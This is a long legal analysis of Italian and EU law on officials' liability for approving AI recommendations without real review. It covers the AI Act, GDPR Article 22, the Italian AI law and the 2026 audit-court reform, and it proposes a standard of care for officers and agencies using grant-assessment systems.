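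Even after 2027, the high-risk rules probably won't cover the grants officer. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether *natural persons* are eligible for essential benefits and services, such as housing benefit. A grant to a company, even one of 100,000 euros, isn't on the list. The EU's amending law also mentions tools that assess applications for public permits and licences, apparently as an example of systems outside the high-risk category.

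A prosecutor who wants to rely on Article 14 also faces the difficulty that the oversight it describes is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, not public budgets. If an officer wrongly approves a housing benefit, the defence could argue that the duty existed to protect the applicant, who lost nothing. This argument isn't very strong, since the same reading of the file would have protected both the applicant and the budget. But a court would still need considerable legal reasoning to derive a standard of care for public spending from the AI Act.

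### When a signature doesn't count as human involvement

Data protection law has required human involvement for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

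In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, European data protection regulators wrote that an agency cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having somebody sign every decision. They said human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision", who should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the system's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

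The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

The regulators' requirement to consider all the relevant data is probably the closest thing in European law to an instruction on how to review. It implies that an officer deciding on a housing benefit has to open the file. It also makes it risky for an agency to check only a sample of small payments, even though that might otherwise be good management. The unchecked decisions would be solely automated, so the agency would need a law authorising them or another exception. An agency that pays grants to companies doesn't have this problem, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

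In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to scores that somebody else relies on. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a loan to a person with a poor score, and SCHUFA had declined to explain in detail how it weighed the data. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision.

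The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank would then have to explain a score it didn't understand, and SCHUFA, which did understand it, would not have to explain it.

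The SCHUFA judgment makes it harder for an agency to argue that its AI only gives advice. The Polish caseworkers who accepted 99.4% of profiles would clearly be drawing strongly on a system. But the Court didn't define "drawing strongly", and a high agreement rate can't be the only test, since careful officers also agree with an accurate system most of the time. The case also involved two separate organisations, so it's less clear how the ruling applies when one agency both runs the system and makes the decision.

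An applicant has reason to complain under Article 22 if an officer refuses the application without reading it, but not if the officer wrongly approves it. Audit courts, by contrast, mostly see wrong approvals. A refusal could still lead to a claim against the officer, because if the applicant wins compensation for a breach of the GDPR, an Italian prosecutor could then try to recover the money from an officer who was grossly negligent.

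### Italian rules on human review

In judgment 8472/2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on the education ministry's use of an algorithm to assign teachers to schools across the country. Some teachers ended up far from home although they had asked for posts elsewhere. The judges accepted that administrations may use algorithms, but required that a human in the process be able to check, validate or refute the automated decision. The decision still belongs to the public body with the legal power to make it, and that body must be able to verify that the result is logical and lawful.

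The teachers won mainly because nobody could understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts, so the judges didn't need to decide how much a human reviewer has to do. An officer who can open the annual accounts and reject the recommendation is *able* to refute it, even if the officer never does. The judgment doesn't settle whether that is enough, and a court could hold that an ability nobody uses is worthless.

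Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code repeats the requirement almost word for word and applies it to automated decisions about contracts. Authorities that buy such systems must also obtain the source code and documentation, and their contracts must provide for someone to correct the system's errors. These rules protect firms as well as individuals. An official who lets an AI choose a supplier is also subject to the code's own definition of gross negligence, which covers failing to carry out checks.

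An older rule, Article 6 of Italy's general law on administrative procedure (Law 241/1990), does bind individual officials. The official in charge of a procedure must assess whether the applicant meets the requirements and must establish the facts. The article makes no exception for facts that a computer supplies. It may be a better basis for a duty to read the file than anything in the AI Act, and it covers grants to firms. But it doesn't specify a method, so the official could argue that they established the facts by running the agency's approved system.

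Article 14 of Law 132/2025, the national AI law, would help answer that argument. The law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), begins with general principles that include human oversight and intervention, and Article 14 applies them to public administration. AI may only support administrative decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible for them.

"Solely responsible" more plausibly means that the officer can't attribute the decision to the computer than that the officer must pay for every mistake the AI makes. The second reading is hard to reconcile with Law 1/2026, which is newer, deals specifically with officials' debts to the state and keeps the threshold at gross negligence. Reliance on a competent authority's opinion rules out gross negligence, but a prosecutor could cite Article 14 to argue that a supporting tool isn't such an authority.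 The officer could still argue that trusting the tool was reasonable in the particular case.

The same article requires administrations to take technical, organisational and training measures so that staff use AI responsibly, but it provides no extra money. An agency with sixty files per officer and no training budget must therefore take these measures with its existing resources.

More detailed guidance could come from the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), which issues technical rules for public administration. In February 2025 it opened a public consultation on draft guidelines for adopting AI. If judges count guidelines as part of the applicable law, as prosecutors argued in the Genoa hospital case, an officer who ignored a specific AgID instruction might commit a manifest breach. But the draft mainly addresses administrations. If guidelines require an agency to organise human oversight,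 the officer still doesn't know whether to compare the application with the accounts.

The National Cybersecurity Agency, not AgID, will be the main body that checks compliance with the AI Act. Under the national rules described in Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*, the agency generally monitors AI systems in use, while AgID supervises the organisations that certify them.

### The decrees of autumn 2026

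In June 2026 the Italian government approved drafts of two decrees under Law 132/2025. Decree 160/2026, on police use of AI and on liability, took effect on 30 September. Decree 179/2026, on national authorities and their powers, took effect on 23 October.

According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), Decree 160/2026 added Article 437-bis to the criminal code. The article makes it a crime not to adopt the security or human oversight measures required for high-risk AI systems, if this endangers life or safety. The penalty is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to national security.

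Piva explained in *AI*, an article in Il Sole 24 Ore, that the June draft covered both intent and gross negligence, with a lower sentence for negligence. The draft isn't a safe guide to the final wording. For example, it set three to ten years for tampering with a high-risk system, while the decree sets two to six years for the basic offence. But Law 132/2025 did allow the government to punish both intent and negligence.

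The crime wouldn't apply to the grants officer, because a wrong grant doesn't endanger anybody's life. It could apply to an Italian police force that used a system like Spain's VioGén without proper oversight. Even then, the commander who set up the process is a likelier defendant than the officer who approved the system's recommendations without checking them, because the crime is failing to *adopt* oversight measures, not failing to use them. The crime also refers to measures for high-risk systems that the AI Act won't require until December 2027, and anyone charged before then will surely raise this in their defence.

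Piva expected judges to decide how serious the negligence was from factors such as how new the technology was, how well it had been tested, and whether the defendant had designed the system or only used it. He also suggested that users might limit themselves to vetting their suppliers and requiring certificates and incident reports by contract. That would be a very low standard for an agency, because a certificate can't show whether anyone reads the files.

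*Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* (Studio Cataldi) explains that companies can also be liable for the new crime. But Italy's 2001 law on corporate liability for crimes excludes the state, regions and municipalities. If a region's system endangered people, a court could punish the vendor itself, but only individuals at the region.

The decree also makes it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI. Under the draft rules, which Negri described in *Justice* in June, a judge could order the other side to produce evidence about the system, including its procedures for human oversight. If there was a breach of the AI Act, the court would presume that it caused the harm unless the defendant proved otherwise. Compliance with the act would not by itself exclude liability. The final decree kept the access to technical documents and the presumption of causation.

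These rules could expose more wrongful refusals. A family that lost its housing benefit might obtain the agency's oversight procedures and win damages. But the presumption concerns only whether a breach caused the harm. It doesn't establish that the officer was negligent, let alone grossly negligent, and nothing suggests that an audit court would apply it to a claim by the state.

### From the agency's breach to the officer's fault

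Suppose an officer spends two minutes on a housing benefit application. The officer compares the family's stated income with the tax register but doesn't check how many people live in the flat, which the AI got wrong. The officer had the authority and competence to change the decision and was able to refute it. Whether two minutes and one comparison were enough depends on what regulators mean by relevant data, or on what a court considers normal care. No European or Italian rule described here sets a minimum time, a list of documents or an acceptable rate of missed errors.

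A breach by the agency or the vendor doesn't show that the officer was at fault either, and it can show that the officer wasn't. The table assumes a high-risk system and an approval in 2028, when Articles 14 and 26 should apply.

| What happened | Who breached the AI Act | What it means for the officer |
|---|---|---|
| The system hid the evidence needed to spot the error | Probably the vendor | The officer could hardly have found the error |
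| The agency put an untrained officer in charge | The agency | The officer has a good argument against gross negligence |
| A manager reversed every override | The agency, because the officer had no real authority | The manager may be more to blame than the officer |
| A trained officer with enough time approved the file unread | Possibly nobody | This is the strongest case for gross negligence |

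In the last row, the officer has rubber-stamped the recommendation without breaching the AI Act, because the Act imposes its duties on the vendor and the agency, not the officer. The agency may have complied too, if it chose a competent officer and monitored the system properly. A prosecutor would need a different source for the officer's personal duty, such as Law 241/1990 or the agency's own checklist.

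The better an agency fulfils its duties, the fewer excuses its officers have. An officer who has training, time and full access to the file can't blame the agency if they approve a recommendation without reading it. If the agency provides none of these, its officers have a defence, and the public bears the loss unless a prosecutor can show that a manager was grossly negligent in organising the work that way.

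## How a standard of care could separate real review from a signature

An agency can meet its duties under the AI Act without telling its officers what to check. If an officer then approves a wrong recommendation, an Italian audit court has to decide under Law 1/2026 whether the mistake was gross negligence. That decision depends largely on where the officer could have found the correct information.

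### When the file contradicts the system

Suppose every document in a firm's file shows 80 employees, but the system has misread the number as 45. Without opening the file, the officer signs a decision stating that the firm has fewer than 50. This is probably gross negligence, because the decision denies a fact that the file indisputably proves and breaks a clear limit.

Caso (2025), in *La (ennesima) riforma della Corte dei conti*, explains that Parliament modelled the definition of gross negligence on a 1988 law about the liability of judges. Under a definition written for rulings, a court compares a decision with the documents behind it. On that reading, it doesn't matter whether the officer who signed misread the documents or never opened them, so it would be no defence to say that someone who never looked at the file can't have denied what was in it.

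The officer also couldn't convincingly argue that the system's output is part of the file and that the file therefore contains both 45 and 80. The system took its number from the accounts, so its copying error doesn't cast doubt on the figure there.

Workload is a more serious defence. According to Caso, audit judges had settled on a two-step test before the reform. They identified the rule that set the expected level of care, then asked how far the official could be expected to follow it under their working conditions. An officer with sixty files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. That is enough time to find a staff number on the first page, but not to work through the accounts of several linked companies.

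### When only an outside enquiry would help

Now suppose the file consistently shows 45 employees because the firm left out the 35 who work for its subsidiary. Only the social security register shows them. The officer reads the whole file, doesn't consult the register, and approves the grant.

It is doubtful whether this is gross negligence, because nothing in the file contradicts the decision. If the programme's regulations clearly required officers to consult the register, skipping it is probably a manifest breach. If only the agency's checklist required it, a prosecutor would have to argue that the checklist counts as applicable law, as prosecutors argued about medical guidelines in the Genoa hospital case. If no instruction required it, the officer has a strong defence.

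The reform's purpose also favours this officer. Pignataro (2026), in *La legge n. 1 del 2026 e i ridisegnati confini della responsabilità*, writes that the reform allows for normal errors of judgment and treats inaction as the greater danger. That helps an officer who thought about the register and reasonably decided that the file was enough, but does less for one who never thought about it and so made no judgment that the reform could protect.

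The public contracts code would make failing to consult the register easier to punish, since its definition of gross negligence covers missing checks. Caso doubts that the special nature of public contracts can justify a separate definition under the constitutional principle of equality. If judges agreed and applied the code's broader definition everywhere, this failure could be gross negligence even without a specific rule.

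An officer who approved this application without opening the file would be just as careless as the one who overlooked 80 employees. But reading the file wouldn't have exposed the error, so a court would struggle to blame the loss on the failure to read it.

### When the error is in the scoring

Suppose the programme also awards points for expected benefits and pays only firms with at least 70. The system reads every fact correctly but gives one sector ten points too many because of a flaw in its training data. A firm that should have 64 points gets 74. The officer reads the file, checks the register and finds nothing wrong.

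This is not gross negligence, because no check available to the officer would have revealed the error. The conclusion would change if the agency had warned its staff that scores in that sector were unreliable.

Del Vecchio and Bignoli (2022), in *Le responsabilità amministrative da algoritmo e Intelligenza Artificiale*, consider who should answer for bad data, malfunctions and unreasonable results. They argue that choosing the data is itself an exercise of public power, so an administration can't leave it to the programmers. In the scoring case, this suggests that the manager who introduced the system is responsible. A manager who skipped a required test or ignored repeated complaints about the sector could well be grossly negligent.

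They also think the audit court could try the vendor, because the vendor's system carries out part of the administration's assessment. But the vendor would be liable there only for intent or gross negligence, and nobody would pay if it remained unclear which component had failed. Law 1/2026 may have made the audit court even more attractive to vendors, because the text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale extends the cap to people who receive a fee for a service, with twice the fee as one of the limits. An agency would usually do better to sue under its contract, provided the contract promised a testable level of accuracy.

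The agency may not be able to recover the grant from the firm. Del Vecchio and Bignoli mention cases in which the recipient relied on the decision in good faith and the administration can no longer annul it. If the vendor and the manager were both careful, the public should bear the loss, because it also benefits when the system works.

### Whether an AI can be a competent authority

Officials aren't grossly negligent if they relied on the opinion of a competent authority. If an AI recommendation counted as such an opinion, even the officer who ignored 80 employees in the file might escape liability.

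The ordinary meaning of "authority" weighs against treating the system's output as an authority's opinion. An authority is a body with legal powers, and its opinion normally answers a question about the rules, such as how to count seasonal workers. The system only reports that a particular firm has 45 employees. The principles in *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), the national AI law, also require people to develop and use AI in a way that respects human decision-making power. An output that relieved officials of their duty to decide would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

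Caso leaves the defence a limited argument. The statute doesn't specify which authorities are competent, so the audit court will have to decide whether the source of an opinion was competent enough to justify serious reliance on it. A lawyer could point out that the system was right 98 times in 100, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't give it any legal powers.

Officers who followed the system would also have complete protection from claims of gross negligence, while those who overrode it would have none. This perverse result would bring back the liability shield for anyone who agreed with the system.

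A more realistic defence is that a human authority endorsed the system. Suppose a ministry issues a circular saying that the system's staff counts are reliable. The circular is an authority's opinion, but it concerns the system in general and doesn't establish how many people work at a particular firm. De Leonardis argues that, even after the reform, the protection officials get from the audit court's checks on contracts covers only the acts the court actually checked. By the same logic, approval of the contract to buy an AI system shouldn't protect officers who approve its later recommendations.

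### Fault in a decision that people and AI make together

German private law offers a way to divide the duties between the agency and the officer. Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, asks what a business must do when its staff can accept or reject an AI's output. The business must choose, instruct and supervise its staff carefully, and it has similar duties for its technology. It must also organise how staff and technology work together. A business with a good employee and a good system can therefore still be at fault if it combines them badly.

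German courts don't require it to prevent every harm. It must take precautions that are possible and reasonable. Mayrhofer uses psychological experiments to identify what is possible, and economics to help decide what is reasonable. A well-known American formula treats someone as negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. If a precaution removes only some of the risk, P should be the part it removes. The formula is controversial, but courts often seem to weigh costs and benefits in a similar way.

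It gives sensible results for the grants agency. As before, a quick check costs 5 euros and catches a third of the errors. A full review costs another 45 euros and catches the rest.

| Grant and error rate | Loss a quick check prevents | Further loss a full review prevents | Reasonable precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000, 5% | €1,667 | €3,333 | Full review |
| €2,000, 5% | €33 | €67 | Full review |
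| €500, 5% | €8 | €17 | Quick check |
| €500, 1% | €2 | €3 | Check a sample |

The agency should calculate how much time a review deserves, because it knows the AI's error rate and sets the officers' workload. An officer shouldn't have to guess in court whether a 500-euro grant deserved half an hour of review.

Mayrhofer adds that human control matters more when the person and the AI assess a case in different ways. An officer who reads the annual accounts can catch a number the AI misread, but one who reads only the AI's summary will probably repeat the mistake, so paying for that kind of review makes little sense.

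Her analysis is about businesses that harm other people, and it doesn't establish what an official owes the state. But it is a good argument for examining the agency's conduct before the officer's.

### What an officer could have to do

An officer's most basic duty would be to compare the AI's output with the document that decides the point. For the size limit, the officer would write down the number of employees and the page where it appears. This is better than asking whether the answer looks plausible. Mayrhofer describes an experiment by Jussupow and colleagues in which physicians made diagnoses from radiological data. They were right about 77% of the time without AI and about 55% when the AI gave wrong advice. Those who set out only to check the AI's assessment often failed to find contrary evidence, or didn't look for it. Having to find the number in the accounts might prevent this,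 but the experiment didn't test such a rule.

A standard of care could also require officers to check for known types of error. If the agency has warned that the system miscounts seasonal workers, an officer handling a hotel's application should check how the system counted them. Skitka's flight experiments provide fairly good support for training people about specific errors, though the task was very different from office work.

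The evidence is better for having officers form a view before they see the recommendation. Jussupow's physicians seemed to ignore wrong advice more often if they had made their own assessment first. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) also cites experiments in which people used algorithms better after making a preliminary decision. An agency might require a preliminary decision only for large grants, and ask officers to record the staff number as well as a provisional "eligible". If the system shows its mark from the start, officers could still record their reasons separately, but this would probably help less.

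There is hardly any evidence on how well referring doubtful cases to a superior works, though the idea seems sensible. A frightened officer could refer every case, so the rule should name the triggers, such as two documents that disagree or an error covered by a recent warning. The superior should also have to give a reasoned answer, because otherwise a second person could sign the file without anyone resolving the doubt.

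### What the agency could have to do

Officers can review recommendations properly only if they have time. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, point out that employers often expect faster decisions after introducing an algorithm, while the staff remain responsible for the results and usually had no say in choosing it. A daily limit on files per officer would address the pressure to decide faster. The evidence for a limit is indirect, such as the finding that pathologists made larger errors under time pressure, and doesn't show whether the limit should be twenty or forty files.

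The agency should also disclose error rates, preferably by type of error. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people checked more carefully when they were warned that errors were possible. But Mayrhofer cites work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human advice, even when the algorithm had done better. Officers who are told only that the system is wrong in 2% of files may become suspicious of all its output. If they also know that most of these errors involve seasonal workers, they can check those files more closely.

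Officers need access to the evidence, and explanations of how the algorithm works are a poor substitute. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and another in which transparency made people worse at detecting errors. A link to the right page of the accounts would probably help an officer more than a diagram of how the system weighs its data.

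One of the least tested proposals is for the agency to add files with known mistakes to an officer's normal work as a test, and to stop any payment on them. The main argument for this is that people quickly come to trust a system that works. Adensamer and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which participants had to spot faulty recommendations from a system that had previously worked well. All of them were complacent to some extent. The study shows why officers might need practice with rare errors, but it doesn't show that planted errors would keep them alert in a real office.

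Planted errors would at least measure the quality of review. If one in every 100 files contained a planted error, an officer who handles sixty files a day would see about three a week. An officer who normally catches three-quarters of them has less than a one in a million chance of missing ten in a row. The agency should plant wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals, or officers will learn that refusing is safe. It should also use the results for training before discipline, since officers who feel trapped may put their effort into recognising the tests.

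### Following a protocol as a defence

Officers would have more reason to accept such duties if fulfilling the duties protected them from liability. A 2017 Italian law gives doctors this kind of protection. Doctors who injure a patient through lack of skill escape criminal punishment if they followed official guidelines that suited the patient's case. The rule doesn't excuse carelessness, and the Court of Cassation has held that it doesn't cover a gross lack of skill either. The patient can still claim compensation.

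A similar rule for officials would protect an officer who followed the agency's review protocol and missed the subsidiary's 35 employees because the protocol didn't require checking the register. It wouldn't protect an officer who ticked "accounts checked" without opening the accounts. An officer who noticed a figure of 80 employees on a page the protocol didn't mention couldn't ignore it, just as a doctor can't follow a guideline that plainly doesn't suit the patient.

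Caso finds some support for this in the public contracts code, which treats a breach of an administration's own rules as gross negligence. Faithfully following those rules could therefore be strong evidence that an official wasn't grossly negligent. Companies already adopt similar internal systems to prevent crimes and workplace accidents, and these can protect them from liability. Caso suggests that administrations do the same for work that could cause losses. The code doesn't cover grants, so for them this argument is reasonable but not an established defence.

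Doctors' guidelines should rest on clinical evidence, but an agency with a large backlog might write a protocol for its own officers that takes ten seconds to follow. A court should therefore give the protocol more weight if the agency has tested how many errors officers catch when they follow it.

### Whether people can do what the standard asks

Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably perform the tasks these policies give them. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. It is also contradictory to ask people to correct a system that an agency bought because it predicts better than they do.

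This is a strong objection to holding officers liable for hidden scoring errors, which the standard outlined here doesn't do. It is a weaker objection to a duty to compare 80 with 50. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Bad advice can lead people to get even very easy comparisons wrong, though. Mayrhofer reports an experiment by Liel and Zalmanson in which people matched items by length. Without advice, they were right about 98% of the time. When an AI gave wrong advice, they followed it in about 27% of the tasks, compared with 19% for wrong advice that supposedly came from people. They followed the AI's wrong advice less often when a second AI gave the correct answer, and they seemed to do better when they thought the task was important.

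A fair standard should therefore require officers to open the accounts and record the number, but not to guarantee that they never misread it. Italy's definition of gross negligence is harsher if judges apply it literally, because a decision can deny an indisputable fact whether the officer never looked or was tired and read 80 as 30. Judges can reduce what the officer owes for a misreading, but it would make more sense to treat that mistake as ordinary negligence.

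Green would rely less on individual reviewers. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after approval. For decisions that need little discretion, an agency could rely mostly on a trustworthy algorithm. The size limit is a good candidate. The agency could connect its system to the social security register and send officers only the cases where the numbers differ. This would probably catch more errors than having officers compare all the numbers themselves. Officers would still need a standard for resolving those cases, and Italian law would still require a person to make the decision.

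### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system they barely control. The operator acts as a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technological system and the people behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, and the operators relied on a reading that misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored earlier problems and the control room's design had hidden the loss of water.

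Green describes how, after a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Something similar could easily happen to a grants officer, because the officer's name is on the decision and every click is logged, while the people who chose the training data may not appear in the file at all.

Limiting the officer's duty to facts the officer could obtain is a partial answer, and judges must already consider the agency's contribution to the loss. But reducing what the officer owes doesn't make anyone else pay. A stronger rule, which Law 1/2026 doesn't include, would require the agency to prove that it gave the officer time, training and access to the evidence before the state could claim anything from the officer.

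It would also help to decide who is responsible for what before the system goes into use. Adensamer and colleagues developed guidelines and a digital tool for assigning these responsibilities and revealing tasks that nobody is responsible for. If the agency records in advance that a named manager must test the scores every quarter, it can't easily claim after a loss that testing them was the officer's job.

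### Forms, logs and what they can hide

Written duties can turn into box-ticking, especially when there are many of them. Caso considers excessive rules the real cause of defensive administration in Italy, so a forty-point checklist for AI review could make the problem worse. A short list of decisive facts to check would be better. An occasional conversation about how the officer reached a decision, a form of process accountability, would also be harder to fake than a ticked box.

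Logs of how long a file was open have similar problems. An officer can leave a file open without reading it, and an experienced one may need only a minute to find the staff number. A log is more useful when it shows whether the officer opened the document that contradicted the system's recommendation.

Counting overrides is a poor test of review because it encourages officers to override. Green notes that European and British guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An agency might respond by expecting its officers to disagree in, say, 5% of cases. If the system is wrong in only 2%, at least three-fifths of those overrides would be mistakes. Planting errors in the recommendations is a better test because the agency knows the right answers. Officers can still game it, for instance by warning each other about the planted errors, so the agency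 should compare the results with ordinary files it has rechecked.

### The same standard for overrides

An officer can also be negligent by rejecting good advice. Suppose the system correctly marks a firm with 80 employees as ineligible, but the officer overrides it without opening the accounts and pays out 100,000 euros. This is as serious as approving the same firm because the system misread the number of employees. Del Vecchio and Bignoli also recognise that an administration may be liable either for following an algorithm's result or for departing from it.

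Misleading instruments led the Three Mile Island operators to override an automatic safety system that was right. A court judging an officer's override of an AI recommendation should similarly ask what information the officer had. The officer has a good defence if they relied on an official register that turned out to be wrong, but not if they relied on a feeling about restaurants.

The officer should record the decisive fact and the document that supports it, whether accepting or overriding the AI's recommendation. Green reports that Allegheny County, by contrast, has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and he thinks researchers should evaluate such measures. Requiring the same short record every time would avoid making agreement the easier choice.

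Wrong refusals need the same scrutiny as wrong approvals, although they rarely lead to a claim by the state. If an officer refuses a firm with 45 employees on a hunch and writes in the decision that it has more than 50, the decision plainly contradicts the file. The agency is then responsible for correcting such mistakes and disciplining an officer who keeps refusing firms without reading their files.
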